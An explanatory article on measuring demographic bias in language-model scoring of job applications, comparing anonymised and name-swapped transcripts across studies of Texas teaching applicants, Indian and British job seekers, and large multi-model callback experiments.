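# Anonymised and identity-modified transcripts as tests of bias in language-model evaluations

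## What is removed, what is replaced, and what is compared

An employer can give a large language model the transcript of a job interview and a list of criteria, and ask for marks. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, built such a system using real applications for teaching posts in Texas. Their model receives a job description, the applicant's résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded answers. It summarises the applicant's qualifications, marks experience, professionalism and fit from 1 to 5, and then gives an overall mark from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). An employer could pick a threshold, say 4, and call back everyone who reaches it.

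A transcript also contains details about who is speaking. A name, a pronoun, a home town or a place in a women's football team is an *identity cue*, a detail from which a reader may infer a person's demographic group. If these cues affect the marks, two people who gave the same answers can get different marks. Researchers test for this by editing the text and scoring it again. Deleting the cues or replacing them with neutral placeholders gives an *anonymised version*. Inserting the cues of a chosen group and leaving the rest unchanged gives an *identity-modified version*. The terms follow Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), who made both kinds of edit to job interview transcripts in *Invisible Filters*. The method works for any record of a person that a model can score, though most experiments so far concern hiring.

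### One passage, three versions

Take an invented applicant who says:

> My name is Priya Raman and I grew up in Chennai. I was running the returns desk since two years when the computers went down, so I kept a paper log and nobody lost a refund. My manager told the owner, "She saved us the whole week." On Sundays I captain a women's kabaddi team.

Anonymised, the passage becomes:

> My name is Person X and I grew up in City Y. I was running the returns desk since two years when the computers went down, so I kept a paper log and nobody lost a refund. My manager told the owner, "They saved us the whole week." On Sundays I captain a sports team.

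And with the cues of an Englishman:

> My name is Oliver Bennett and I grew up in Leeds. I was running the returns desk since two years when the computers went down, so I kept a paper log and nobody lost a refund. My manager told the owner, "He saved us the whole week." On Sundays I captain a men's rugby team.

The interviewer presumably wants to mark the story of the paper log, which is the same word for word in all three versions. But both edited versions also keep "since two years", which is common in Indian English, where most British speakers would say "for two years". In the anonymised version, the phrase is a *residual cue*, a trace of identity that the editor missed or chose to leave. In the third version, it seems out of place coming from Oliver from Leeds. Replacing kabaddi with rugby also changes more than nationality and gender, since a model may associate different things with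 the two sports.

Researchers differ in how much they edit. Rao and colleagues replaced names, cities and similar details with placeholders in every transcript. For their identity-modified versions, they replaced only the name placeholders with invented names, so a candidate with a new name still comes from City Y. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, colleges, titles, third-person pronouns and mentions of a husband or wife. They then added names, titles and pronouns to suggest a particular race and gender, and a college chosen at random from three Texas universities, regardless of race or gender. Changing only the name leaves little doubt about what caused any difference in score, but the model may barely detect the change. A heavier edit signals identity more strongly but also changes other details that could affect the score.

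### Experiments on human employers

Social scientists developed this kind of test on people. Labour surveys show that groups fare differently at work, but they omit much of what an employer sees, so researchers can never be sure that two workers who look alike in the survey looked alike to the employer. Audit studies addressed this by sending matched pairs of trained actors to real job interviews. But actors are expensive, differ in many small ways, and know what the study is about, which may change how they behave. A *correspondence experiment* avoids most of these problems by sending employers matched written applications that differ in their identity cues and using the employers' replies as the outcome. Early examples come mostly from Britain, starting with a study by Jowell and Prescott-Clarke in 1970, though in some of them the minority and majority applications did not fully match on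 skills.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers in 2001 and 2002. They adapted the résumés from those of real job seekers and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool. Most advertisements received two résumés from each pool, and within each pair they randomly gave one a distinctively African-American name and the other a distinctively White name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are common among African-Americans but which many people did not associate with them.

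Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names, a difference of 3.20 percentage points and a ratio of 1.50. Because the names were assigned at random, nothing else on the résumés can explain the difference. The researchers estimated that a White name raised callbacks as much as eight more years of experience. The gap was wider among stronger résumés. With White names, nearly 11% of the stronger résumés got callbacks, compared with 8.5% of the weaker ones, but the extra credentials helped much less on résumés with African-American names.

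Two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran the same kind of test on a far larger scale, sending 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They sent up to four pairs of applications per job, each pair with one distinctively Black and one distinctively White name. Employers contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones within 30 days. The adjusted gap is 2.1 points, or 9% of the Black contact rate. This is proportionally smaller than in earlier work. A 2017 meta-analysis by Quillian and colleagues found that White applicants typically received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants in recent American experiments. Part of the difference arises because companies in the newer experiment contacted a far larger share of applicants overall, and a gap of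 about two points is a smaller proportion of a 23% contact rate than of a 6% one.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Across all 108 companies, men and women fared about equally, but Kline and colleagues estimate that the gender gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

Both experiments have limits that also apply to tests of models. They measure an employer's first reply, so they cannot detect bias later in hiring or among applicants whose qualifications differ from those on the invented résumés. They also vary names, which suggest race without stating it, so an employer may overlook the name or not read it as intended. As Bertrand and Mullainathan point out, the results describe people with distinctive names, who may not be typical of their group.

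### From callbacks to scores

An employer reads a given application once, under one name, so a researcher studying the name's effect has to compare averages over many applications. With a model, the researcher can submit the same application under every name being tested and compare the responses, which experiments on human recruiters can't quite do. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each real application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 24,024 Black–White pairs to each of fourteen models.

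Three quantities are easy to confuse. Suppose that people from groups A and B have been interviewed. The *group gap* on the original transcripts is the average score of A's transcripts minus the average score of B's. The group gap on the anonymised transcripts is the same difference after names and other identity cues have been removed. Both gaps compare different people who said different things. The *cue effect* is the average difference in score between versions of the same transcript that carry different cues.

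Some notation helps to relate them. Write S(x, c) for the score that a model gives to a text with content x and cue c. The cue can be *a* (the cues of group A), *b* (those of group B) or 0 (placeholders). Content here means everything that the edit leaves alone, including accent on the page, habits of phrasing and any residual cues, so x should not be read as merit. Where the model's marks vary from one run to the next, S stands for the average over runs. Then, with avg_A and avg_B for averages over the two groups' own transcripts:

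original gap = avg_A S(x, *a*) − avg_B S(x, *b*)

anonymised gap = avg_A S(x, 0) − avg_B S(x, 0)

Subtract the second line from the first and collect the terms for each group:

original gap = anonymised gap + { avg_A [S(x, *a*) − S(x, 0)] − avg_B [S(x, *b*) − S(x, 0)] }

The original gap equals the anonymised gap plus the average change from adding A's cues to A's texts, minus the average change from adding B's cues to B's texts. This is an arithmetic identity, so it holds for any scores, whether or not the model is fair.

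Suppose the original transcripts have average scores of 3.40 for group A and 3.00 for group B, and the anonymised versions average 3.35 and 3.05. Anonymising narrows the gap from 0.40 to 0.30. The identity cues had raised A's average by 0.05 and lowered B's by the same amount, which accounts for the 0.10 reduction.

Placeholders may themselves lower scores, because a name like "Person X" reads oddly. If they lower every text's score by the same amount, that amount appears in both halves of the bracket and cancels. If they lower one group's scores more, perhaps because its members mention more people and places, the difference is included in the 0.10 and looks like an effect of identity.

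### Why the 0.10 is not the effect of a name swap

It is tempting to read the 0.10 as what would happen if the applicants exchanged names. That would be right if a cue moved every text by the same amount. But the bracket combines the effect of A's cues on A's texts with the effect of B's cues on B's texts, and says nothing about B's cues on A's texts, which is half of what a swap involves. Suppose the researcher now runs the swaps as well, and finds these averages:

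| | With A's cues | Anonymised | With B's cues | Cue effect (A's cues minus B's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's texts | 3.40 | 3.35 | 3.20 | 0.20 |
| Group B's texts | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 |

All four earlier numbers still appear, but B's cues lower the scores of A's texts by 0.15 and those of B's own texts by only 0.05. The cue effect is therefore 0.20 in one set of texts and 0.05 in the other, and neither equals 0.10. This pattern is plausible. If A's interviews are stronger, it resembles the result in Boston and Chicago, where the name made more difference on the better résumés.

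A related problem arises in economics. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) consider a decision-maker who sees a person's group and other signals. They split the gap between groups into a direct effect of group membership and a remainder that arises through the signals, and show that the split can depend on whose signals are used to measure the direct effect. In the invented table, measuring the cue effect on A's texts attributes 0.20 of the 0.40 gap to cues and 0.20 to content. Measuring it on B's texts attributes 0.05 to cues and 0.35 to content. Bohren and colleagues also give an average of the two, which here attributes 0.125 to cues. All of these figures are correct, as is the 0.10 from anonymising, but they measure different things about the same model. A study that reports "the share of the gap due to names" therefore has to state which texts carried the names.

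### What may lie behind the other 0.30

The gap that survives anonymisation has at least three possible sources, which the subtraction does not distinguish. Group A may have given better answers. Its members may have given equally good answers in a style that the model scores more highly. Or the model may still detect the speaker's group and score the answers differently because of it. The supplement to Gaebler and colleagues' *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* gives two plausible cues to a speaker's group: a past job that far more women than men hold, and a dialect of English that readers associate with one ethnic group.

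*Content vs. Form* (Kunievsky and Pertusi, 2026) estimates how much of a gap in essay scores comes from content and how much from style. In its sample of persuasive essays by American students, those of high socioeconomic status scored 0.67 points above those of low status on a scale from 1 to 6. A language model rewrote each essay several times, with instructions to keep the argument and change the wording. Statistical models fitted to human graders' marks then scored the rewrites. The study attributes 69% of the gap to content, 26% to style and 5% to differences in how graders marked the two groups. These shares depend on the assumptions that content and style contribute separately to the score and that the rewrites leave the argument unchanged. Both are demanding assumptions, because a clearer sentence often makes an argument stronger. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that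 a gap between two groups' texts is entirely due to quality or entirely due to style.

Whether a preference for one style is a fault in the scoring depends on the job. Teachers have to explain things clearly in speech. Warehouse stock pickers need that skill much less, so a model that rewards polish when scoring them is measuring something the employer has little reason to want.

### Three claims that the numbers can support

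"The model is biased" can mean that scores differ between groups, that a cue changes scores, or that the evaluation discriminates. In the invented case, the 0.40 gap shows that scores differ, and the cue effects of 0.20 and 0.05 show that cues change scores. Neither claim follows from the other. If group A had given better interviews but lost marks for its names, the two effects could have cancelled out and left no gap.

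The averages alone cannot support the claim of discrimination, which also requires a view about which applicants should have received the same mark. Bohren and colleagues argue that every study of discrimination takes a position on who counts as equally qualified, often without saying so. If two applicants are equally qualified when everything on the page apart from the cue is the same, only the cue effect counts as discrimination. If they are equally qualified when they would do the job equally well, some of the 0.30 may count too, because people who would do equally good work can still interview differently. Discrimination law also has its own standards.

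Their example is a hypothetical doctor who uses a nurse's notes to decide which patients to screen for bowel cancer. One economist gives the doctor identical notes for Black and White patients and finds that the doctor recommends screening slightly less often for the White patients. A second has patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds that the doctor recommends screening slightly more often for the White patients, because the nurse records their histories in more serious language. A third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds that White patients are far more likely to get the recommendation, because Black patients less often know their family's medical history. The doctor behaves the same way throughout, but the direction of the finding depends on what each economist holds equal between patients.

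A name-replacement test measures only whether the names themselves affect the score. Gaebler and colleagues describe the extreme case, a system that strips out names and pronouns before it scores anything. It would rightly pass any test that only swaps names, since the names cannot affect it, but it could still mark an applicant down for speaking the way people from her neighbourhood do.

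## Interview transcripts scored without names and with replaced names

Two research teams have each removed and replaced identity cues in transcripts of real interviews. Rao and colleagues compared Indian with British job seekers, then changed the names in some of the Indian transcripts. Gaebler and colleagues worked with the Texas teaching applications. Rao's team used GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, and the newest of the eleven models Gaebler's team used came out in the summer of 2024. Developers have since released several generations of models, so the scores below are evidence about these older models and only indirectly about what an employer would use today.

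### Indian and British interviews without names

The Indian group was 100 students from one university. Rao and colleagues recruited the British group, 100 people living in the UK or Ireland, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone was looking for work. Each person recorded video answers to five questions, with no interviewer present. The first was "Tell me about yourself", and the researchers drew the other four at random from a pool on work experience, leadership, personality, career goals, skills and behaviour in particular situations. The interview was not for a specific job. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, transcribed the recordings, and technical failures left 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts.

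After anonymising the transcripts, the researchers asked each model to act as a recruiter and told it not to speculate about the candidate's identity or background. It rated statements from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings into scores for four traits. Hireability covers statements such as "I would be willing to hire him/her", and positive impression covers how competent the candidate seemed and how well the interview went. Self-promotion covers making one's talents and accomplishments known. Storytelling has a single item, on whether the candidate told a clear and concise story.

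On hireability, positive impression and storytelling, the median scores ran from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK ones. Rao and colleagues tested the difference with the Mann–Whitney test, which is based on rankings. It compares each Indian transcript with each UK one, here 99 × 95 = 9,405 pairs, and counts the pairs in which the Indian one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. If the two groups scored alike, the count would be about half the number of pairs. For hireability under GPT-4o, it was 2,284.5, or 24% of the pairs. The table gives the other counts as percentages calculated in the same way.

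The last column gives a regression estimate of how much higher a UK transcript scores than an Indian one that matches it on five measures of language: variety of vocabulary, average sentence length, reading ease, and the frequency of hedging words ("maybe") and assertive words ("certainly").

| Trait | Pairs won by the Indian transcript, GPT-4o | Pairs won by the Indian transcript, Gemini Flash 1.5 | UK advantage after language controls (points) |
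|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 24% | 20% | 0.444 |
| Positive impression | 23% | 20% | 0.490 |
| Self-promotion | 39% | 47% | 0.275 |
| Storytelling | 21% | 25% | 0.826 |

Each of the differences is very unlikely to be due to chance, except Gemini's on self-promotion, where the two groups scored about the same. The figures in the last column have margins of error of about 0.2 points either way. Rao and colleagues do not report which model's scores they used for those figures.

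These results all measure the group gap on anonymised transcripts, as described in the previous section. The researchers did not score the transcripts with the real names left in, so the experiment cannot show whether anonymising narrowed the gap, widened it or left it unchanged.

### What the language measures pick up

Rao and colleagues also use the regression to work out which style the models prefer. Sentence length and reading ease both have negative coefficients for every trait. From this they infer that the models may reward sophisticated vocabulary and penalise long sentences, which could count against speakers of formal Indian English. The part about vocabulary holds up. The part about sentences doesn't, because the measure of reading ease, the Flesch score, already contains sentence length:

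reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

For hireability, one more word per sentence directly lowers the predicted score by 0.014. It also lowers reading ease by 1.015, which raises the predicted score by 0.016 because the coefficient on reading ease is −0.016. The two effects nearly cancel, leaving +0.002, and they nearly cancel for the other three traits too. Sentence length therefore made almost no difference in these interviews, but longer words went with higher scores. An extra tenth of a syllable per word goes with about 0.14 more points of hireability. Sentence length is also a doubtful measure here, since speech has no punctuation and the transcription software decides where a sentence ends.

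Rao and colleagues' measure of vocabulary variety has a similar problem. It divides the number of distinct words by the total number of words, and this ratio falls as a text gets longer because speakers keep reusing words like "the" and "I". The regression doesn't control for the length of the answers, so the ratio's negative coefficients for self-promotion and storytelling may mean only that people who talked for longer got better marks. If the UK participants said more, that could explain part of their advantage.

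### Explanations other than culture

Rao and colleagues suggest that the gap that remains after the language controls reflects culturally conditioned preferences in the models. But the UK coefficient captures every difference between these two groups that the five measures miss, including what they said.

Age is the most serious rival explanation for the UK advantage. Every Indian participant was a student aged 18 to 23, while half of the 100 UK participants were 30 or older and 36 were not students. Older participants are more likely to have led something, which makes a question about leadership easier to answer. The UK advantage is also largest in storytelling, where a good answer describes a situation, what the speaker did about it and how it turned out. Someone with ten years of work has more of those stories to tell than someone with two years of university. The researchers acknowledge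 the mismatch and recommend that future studies match participants on age or professional background. They do not report a comparison between the Indian students and the younger UK students, which would have been a rough first check.

The groups also differed in first language. The UK group included only people whose first language was English, whereas the Indian participants reported professional fluency. English was presumably a second or third language for many of them, and people speaking a second language may simplify a story or lose track of it. If the models mark this down, they would also penalise many applicants who live in Britain, so the penalty would not be the same as a preference for British culture. Adding a group of UK residents who learned English later in life would help to separate the two effects.

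Transcription can also bias the scores, because speech recognition does worse on some accents than on others and a transcript doesn't show the model whether the speaker or the software garbled a sentence. Rao and colleagues used Whisper's base model, one of its smaller versions. In *Svarah* (2023), a benchmark of Indian-accented English, only Whisper's medium and large versions had word error rates (wrong, missing and added words per hundred words spoken) below 10%. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports worse results on a different set of recordings, with error rates on Indian accents of 17.6% for the small version and 19.0% for a recent large one. About half of the large version's errors on Indian accents were words that nobody had said. It inserted almost ten such words per hundred spoken, compared with about one per hundred on American accents.

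However, Rao and colleagues checked 30% of their transcripts by hand and found that most errors involved names of people, places and the like, which the placeholders then replaced. Transcription errors therefore probably don't explain most of so large a gap. They could still explain some of it, and error rates for each group would have shown how serious this concern was.

The UK participants may simply have interviewed better. The researchers acknowledge that the study can't rule this out, because no human recruiter rated the interviews. They still find the gap concerning because, they say, both groups were randomly selected job seekers, but this argument is weak. Random samples of two populations can differ because the populations do, and neither group was a random sample of job seekers, because one came from a single university and the other from people who had signed up to a research website.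 Human ratings would help, but British recruiters might share any bias in the models, so ratings from both countries would be better.

Gemini scored the Indian speakers far lower than the UK speakers on hireability but about the same on self-promotion. This is some evidence against a blanket penalty on Indian English, which should have lowered the self-promotion scores too. The scores look more like those of people who mentioned their achievements as readily as the UK speakers did but told less complete stories about them. The evidence is weak because a model could also prefer one style when scoring some traits but not others.

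The gap is large with both models, so an employer who used either one to screen these 194 people would have favoured the UK group. Nobody has measured the facts about the interviews needed to judge whether that would have been unfair.

### Eight versions of fifty Indian transcripts

Comparing versions of the same transcript avoids all of these problems, because the age, accent and transcription errors stay the same when the name changes. Rao and colleagues picked 50 of the Indian transcripts at random and made eight identity-modified versions of each, one for every combination of gender, region (North or South India) and caste (upper or lower). Caste is a hereditary social rank that many Indian surnames indicate. The researchers collected 60 names, five to ten for each combination, and gave each version a random name from the appropriate list. To save money and energy, they used only GPT-4o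 to score the 400 texts.

Neither region nor caste had a statistically significant effect on any of the four traits. Gender had a significant effect on hireability (p = .031) and positive impression (p = .034), but not on self-promotion (p = .149) or storytelling (p = .095). Here p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the names made no difference. A follow-up comparison for hireability gave p = .275, and the researchers concluded that the gender effects may not be robust.

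That follow-up is hard to interpret. It used Tukey's test, which corrects for the chance differences that appear when a researcher compares many pairs of groups. With two genders there is only one pair, so there is nothing to correct, and the p-value should have stayed close to .031. The jump to .275 suggests that the follow-up compared something else, perhaps the eight individual combinations, or that it ignored the matching of versions by transcript. A better reason for caution is that three cues and four traits make twelve tests, so a couple of p-values around .03 are not very surprising, especially when hireability and positive impression measure nearly the same thing.

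Rao and colleagues also do not report which gender scored higher, or by how much. So the result is best read as showing no sign of an effect of caste or region, and an inconclusive hint of an effect of gender. The test may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

Tests of newer models have produced a similar result on caste. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score machine-written résumés for 14 jobs in India. Overall, scores did not differ significantly between résumés with surnames from the castes and tribes that the Indian constitution protects and those with other surnames.

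Scores for some individual pairs of names did differ widely. GPT-OSS-120B scored an IT résumé with two qualifications removed at 55 out of 100 under the name "Pooja Nadar", whose surname is in the protected category, and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". Another model scored a legal résumé at 78 under "Sneha Yadav", also in the protected category, and 55 under "Sneha Jha". Roy and colleagues found these pairs by looking through the scores afterwards, and with so many names and résumés, some large gaps will occur by chance. Because one gap favours the protected category and the other doesn't, they are better evidence of unstable scores than of bias against a caste.

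But Roy and colleagues describe the Indian evidence as mixed and cite a 2025 study by Zaveri and Shah in which models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often.

### How the Texas applications changed identity

The school district's applicants are a more uniform group than the Indian and British job seekers because they all wanted teaching jobs in the same district. Gaebler and colleagues obtained 1,373 applications through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. Two-thirds of the applicants were women; 45% were Black, 39% White and 10% Hispanic. The researchers coded race and gender themselves by watching the videos. When a second person coded 50 applicants, the two coders agreed on gender for 98% and on race for 90%.

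The editing went as follows:

1. The researchers went through the résumés by hand and removed addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and other people's names. Software then extracted the text of the résumés and transcribed the videos.
2. They masked the applicant's name, title, pronouns and college. A historically Black college or a women's college would give the applicant away. Pronouns turn up because applicants quote pupils and colleagues talking about them.
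3. They put fixed placeholders over details that could contradict a new identity. These included mentions of marriage, parenthood and ethnic background or appearance, as well as the locations of jobs that the applicant held during college.
4. They filled the gaps with the new identity. The three Texas universities that they used rank close together and have large, diverse student bodies.

Gaebler and colleagues wanted each name to signal race and gender strongly and to be believable as a whole, without, for example, pairing a first name from one Asian ethnicity with a surname from another. They took a random sample of 100,000 names from North Carolina's public voter file. They then used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that capture its associations, to convert each first name and each surname into 256 numbers. For each of the eight combinations of race and gender,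 they trained a statistical model to estimate from these numbers the probability that a person with that name belonged to the group. They ranked the names by this probability, dropped repeated first names and kept the top twenty.

These applications therefore have unusually distinctive names, like the résumés sent to employers in Boston and Chicago. But the results don't seem to depend on a few odd names. When the researchers allowed each name its own effect on the score, these effects were small and the differences between groups stayed much the same.

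The researchers then ran a manipulation check, which tests whether a model can recognise the identity that the new details are meant to convey. They gave each model the edited applications and asked only for the applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Claude 2 and the two Mistral models sometimes refused to answer or produced nonsense, but when they named a race and gender, these were usually the intended ones. The check shows that a model can infer the identity when asked, but it may not use it when scoring.

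Rao and colleagues report no such check, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o recognised the castes that the names were meant to convey and ignored them, or did not recognise them.

### Slightly higher scores for women and minority applicants

Each application had eight versions, so every model scored 6,408 texts. On average, the models scored versions with women's names somewhat higher than those with men's. They also generally scored the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions somewhat higher than the White ones, though these racial differences varied more between models than the gender differences did and were smaller in Mistral's scores. The original eight models all showed the same general pattern on gender, and the three models the researchers added for the published version did not change the overall conclusion.

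To see what this would mean for hiring, Gaebler and colleagues calculated the share of each group that would pass at every possible threshold. The differences were a few percentage points and were largest at the highest thresholds. For example, if 30% of the male versions passed, perhaps 32% or 33% of the female versions would. That difference is about as large as the gap in callbacks between White and Black names at big American companies, but in the opposite direction.

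Mixtral 8x7B's results are less trustworthy than the other models' because it gave no usable rating for about a quarter of the applications. It failed 6.3 percentage points more often on the Asian versions than on the White ones, so its averages for those two groups do not cover the same set of applications.

In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, the version published in *Behavioral Science & Policy*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggest that post-training causes models to favour women and minority applicants. In post-training, developers adjust the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, in part to remove biases it picked up there, and they may overcorrect. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because that would require comparing the same model before and after post-training.

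The researchers ruled out some other explanations by changing the task. They ran these checks on GPT-3.5, whose differences between groups had been about average.

The wording of the instructions mattered little. GPT-4 produced four new versions by translating them into a foreign language and back, which replaced "teacher" with "educator" and "fit" with "suitability". The effects varied only slightly more across versions than estimation error would predict. They also persisted when the model no longer had to write a summary before giving its marks, and when it saw the résumé without the interview, even though the interview contains many of the pronouns.

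The school district was another possible explanation, because its pupils are unusually diverse and a model might reasonably favour a diverse staff for them. Gaebler and colleagues therefore replaced it throughout with a mostly White district in West Virginia, but women and minority applicants still scored higher. Finally, they instructed the model to follow the discrimination guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and the differences remained. This may be the most useful check for employers, since adding a sentence about fairness to the prompt is the easiest remedy available. However, the result comes from only one model, which was among the weaker ones in the study.

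### Scoring the Texas applications with the cues removed

Gaebler and colleagues also scored the original applications to see how the real applicants would fare, and computed adverse impact ratios. An *adverse impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by a reference group's. If 40% of women and 50% of men pass, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under the EEOC's "four-fifths rule", a ratio of 0.8 or lower is a warning sign.

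The ratios depended heavily on the employer's passing threshold. When applicants needed a 5 from GPT-3.5 to pass, women passed more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. At a threshold of 4, White applicants passed more often, and men and women passed at nearly equal rates. At 3, all the groups passed at nearly equal rates. These estimates are imprecise, particularly for Hispanic applicants, of whom there were about 80. Almost all of the eleven models in the published version would raise concerns under the four-fifths rule at some threshold.

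The researchers then scored the anonymised versions. Individual evaluations changed, but the adverse impact ratios barely did, so the gap between real groups was about the same with and without names, pronouns and other obvious cues. This fits with the small effects in the replacement experiment. A cue that shifts selection rates by a few percentage points will not change a ratio much, and with 801 real people such a shift is hard to distinguish from noise.

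Remaining cues to applicants' identity may have contributed to the differences that remained. To find out how much of this information was left, the researchers turned the texts into embeddings and trained a statistical model to predict each applicant's race and gender from them. They measured its success on applications outside the training set by the area under the curve (AUC). For gender, this is the probability that the model rates a random woman as more likely to be a woman than a random man. Guessing gives 50% and perfect prediction 100%.

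The two versions of the study differ on how much anonymising the transcripts hides race and gender. In the 2024 preprint, both were generally easier to predict from the original text, though prediction from the anonymised text was still quite accurate. In the supplement to the published version, the AUC was very high and anonymising made little difference to it. The preprint used a small embedding model and the supplement used a large one. Gaebler and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, but the larger model may simply register subtler cues that anonymising leaves in the text. How much anonymising hides would then depend on who or what reads the transcript. An editor who checks a transcript by eye and finds nothing revealing has not shown that a model couldn't predict race or gender from it.

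A prediction model of this kind learns to distinguish the groups from hundreds of labelled examples, while a language model scoring one application has had no such training. A high AUC therefore shows that the text contains information about group membership, but not that the language model's scores depend on it.

### Why one name test found an effect and the other almost none

The two tests disagree less than their headlines suggest. Gender is the only characteristic both varied. Women's names did slightly better in Texas, and gender was the only cue that showed any sign of an effect in the Indian transcripts, although the direction of that effect is unknown. The Texas test also found racial differences, but the Indian test varied region and caste instead of race. If post-training caused the Texas result, it would be unsurprising for a name that suggests a Black applicant to move the score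 when a lower-caste surname does not, because American developers have presumably worked harder on American categories.

The cues also differed in strength. In an interview transcript, a candidate's name appears only where the candidate says it, which may be only once, at the start, and Rao and colleagues changed only that name. In the Texas study, the name was hard to miss because it appeared in the instructions to the model, which introduced the text as that person's application. A title and pronouns could also reinforce the gender cue.

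Instructions are a less convincing explanation. GPT-4o was told not to speculate about the Indian candidates' identity, which may have weakened any effect of the names. But GPT-3.5 kept favouring women and minority applicants in Texas after the researchers told it to follow the EEOC's guidelines. The instructions and models were different in the two cases, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Names can affect GPT-4o's judgments. It was among the eleven models in the published Texas study. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used matched résumés in a Japanese setting, it favoured women's names more strongly than the other four models did. The choice of model alone therefore can't explain the Indian result.

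The Texas researchers compared versions of 801 applications, while the Indian study compared versions of only 50 transcripts. The effect in the Texas study was small, and one of the same size could easily have gone unnoticed in the Indian transcripts. Sample size and the strength of the cue are probably the main reasons for the different results, but the studies differ in too many ways to say how much each contributed. Scoring all 99 Indian transcripts again, with the candidate's name in the instructions and matching pronouns in the answers, would help answer that question.

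## Name-replacement experiments across many models and over time

Since the Texas study, larger experiments have tested dozens of models, some from September 2026, on hiring, investment and judgements of character. In hiring, most of the recent models treat women's and minority names the same as others or slightly better, but on other questions the same names can lower a score.

### Callbacks for Black and White names

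Gao and colleagues collected 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level American jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in a pair differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The names came from the experiments on human employers. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a callback.

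GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only one of the fourteen models from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It called back only the White-named applicant in 953 of them and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, about the same as Kline and colleagues found at large American companies. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

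The researchers also compared men's and women's names of the same race, using 48,048 pairs for each of thirteen models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was again the exception, favouring men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve favoured women. The table shows both gaps for six of the models. Positive numbers mean more callbacks for White or men's names, and negative numbers more for Black or women's names.

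| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (no clear gap) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (no clear gap) | +0.11 (no clear gap) |

Gao and colleagues report that the racial and gender gaps are correlated across models, and they suggest that post-training shifts both together. GPT-3.5 Turbo fits this pattern, as the only model that favoured White names and the only one that favoured men. The correlation is loose, though, because Claude 3 Haiku had by far the strongest preference for women but no clear racial gap.

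Changing the name can change many decisions even when the overall gap is small. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, 3.01 points, but it gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, a *flip rate* of 15%. The flip rate counts changed decisions in either direction. The Black-named applicant did better in roughly 2,180 of these pairs and the White-named one in roughly 1,460, so most of the changes cancelled out. Some of the changes may have nothing to do with race, because any small edit can tip a close decision.

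### The same names on other questions

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) examines whether a name that helps an applicant get hired also helps on other questions. Törnberg inserted 200 first names, 40 each for Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people, into 211 short biographical texts. Nineteen models then answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the people described, giving about four million answers. Törnberg compared the answers for each minority name with those for a White name of the same gender in the same text.

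On hireability, every model answered "yes" more often for Black names than for White ones, by 3.1 points on average, and more often for Arab names, by 7.6 points. Ratings of self-discipline were lower than for White names, by an average of 6.0 points for Black names and about 3 points each for Arab, Asian and Hispanic names. Asian names raised ratings of intelligence by 4.3 points but lowered ratings of confidence by 3.6 and of leadership by 3.2, which matches the stereotype of the clever but unassertive Asian employee. The models more often judged people with Hispanic names intelligent, and also more often judged them poor.

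Most of these effects are small. Of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and group, only 116 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Törnberg therefore also relies on agreement between models. For example, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, though the difference was significant in only one. This agreement is weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be, because all the models were given the same texts and names. If a few names on one list happened to have an unflattering association unrelated to race, they could shift all 19 models' ratings in the same direction.

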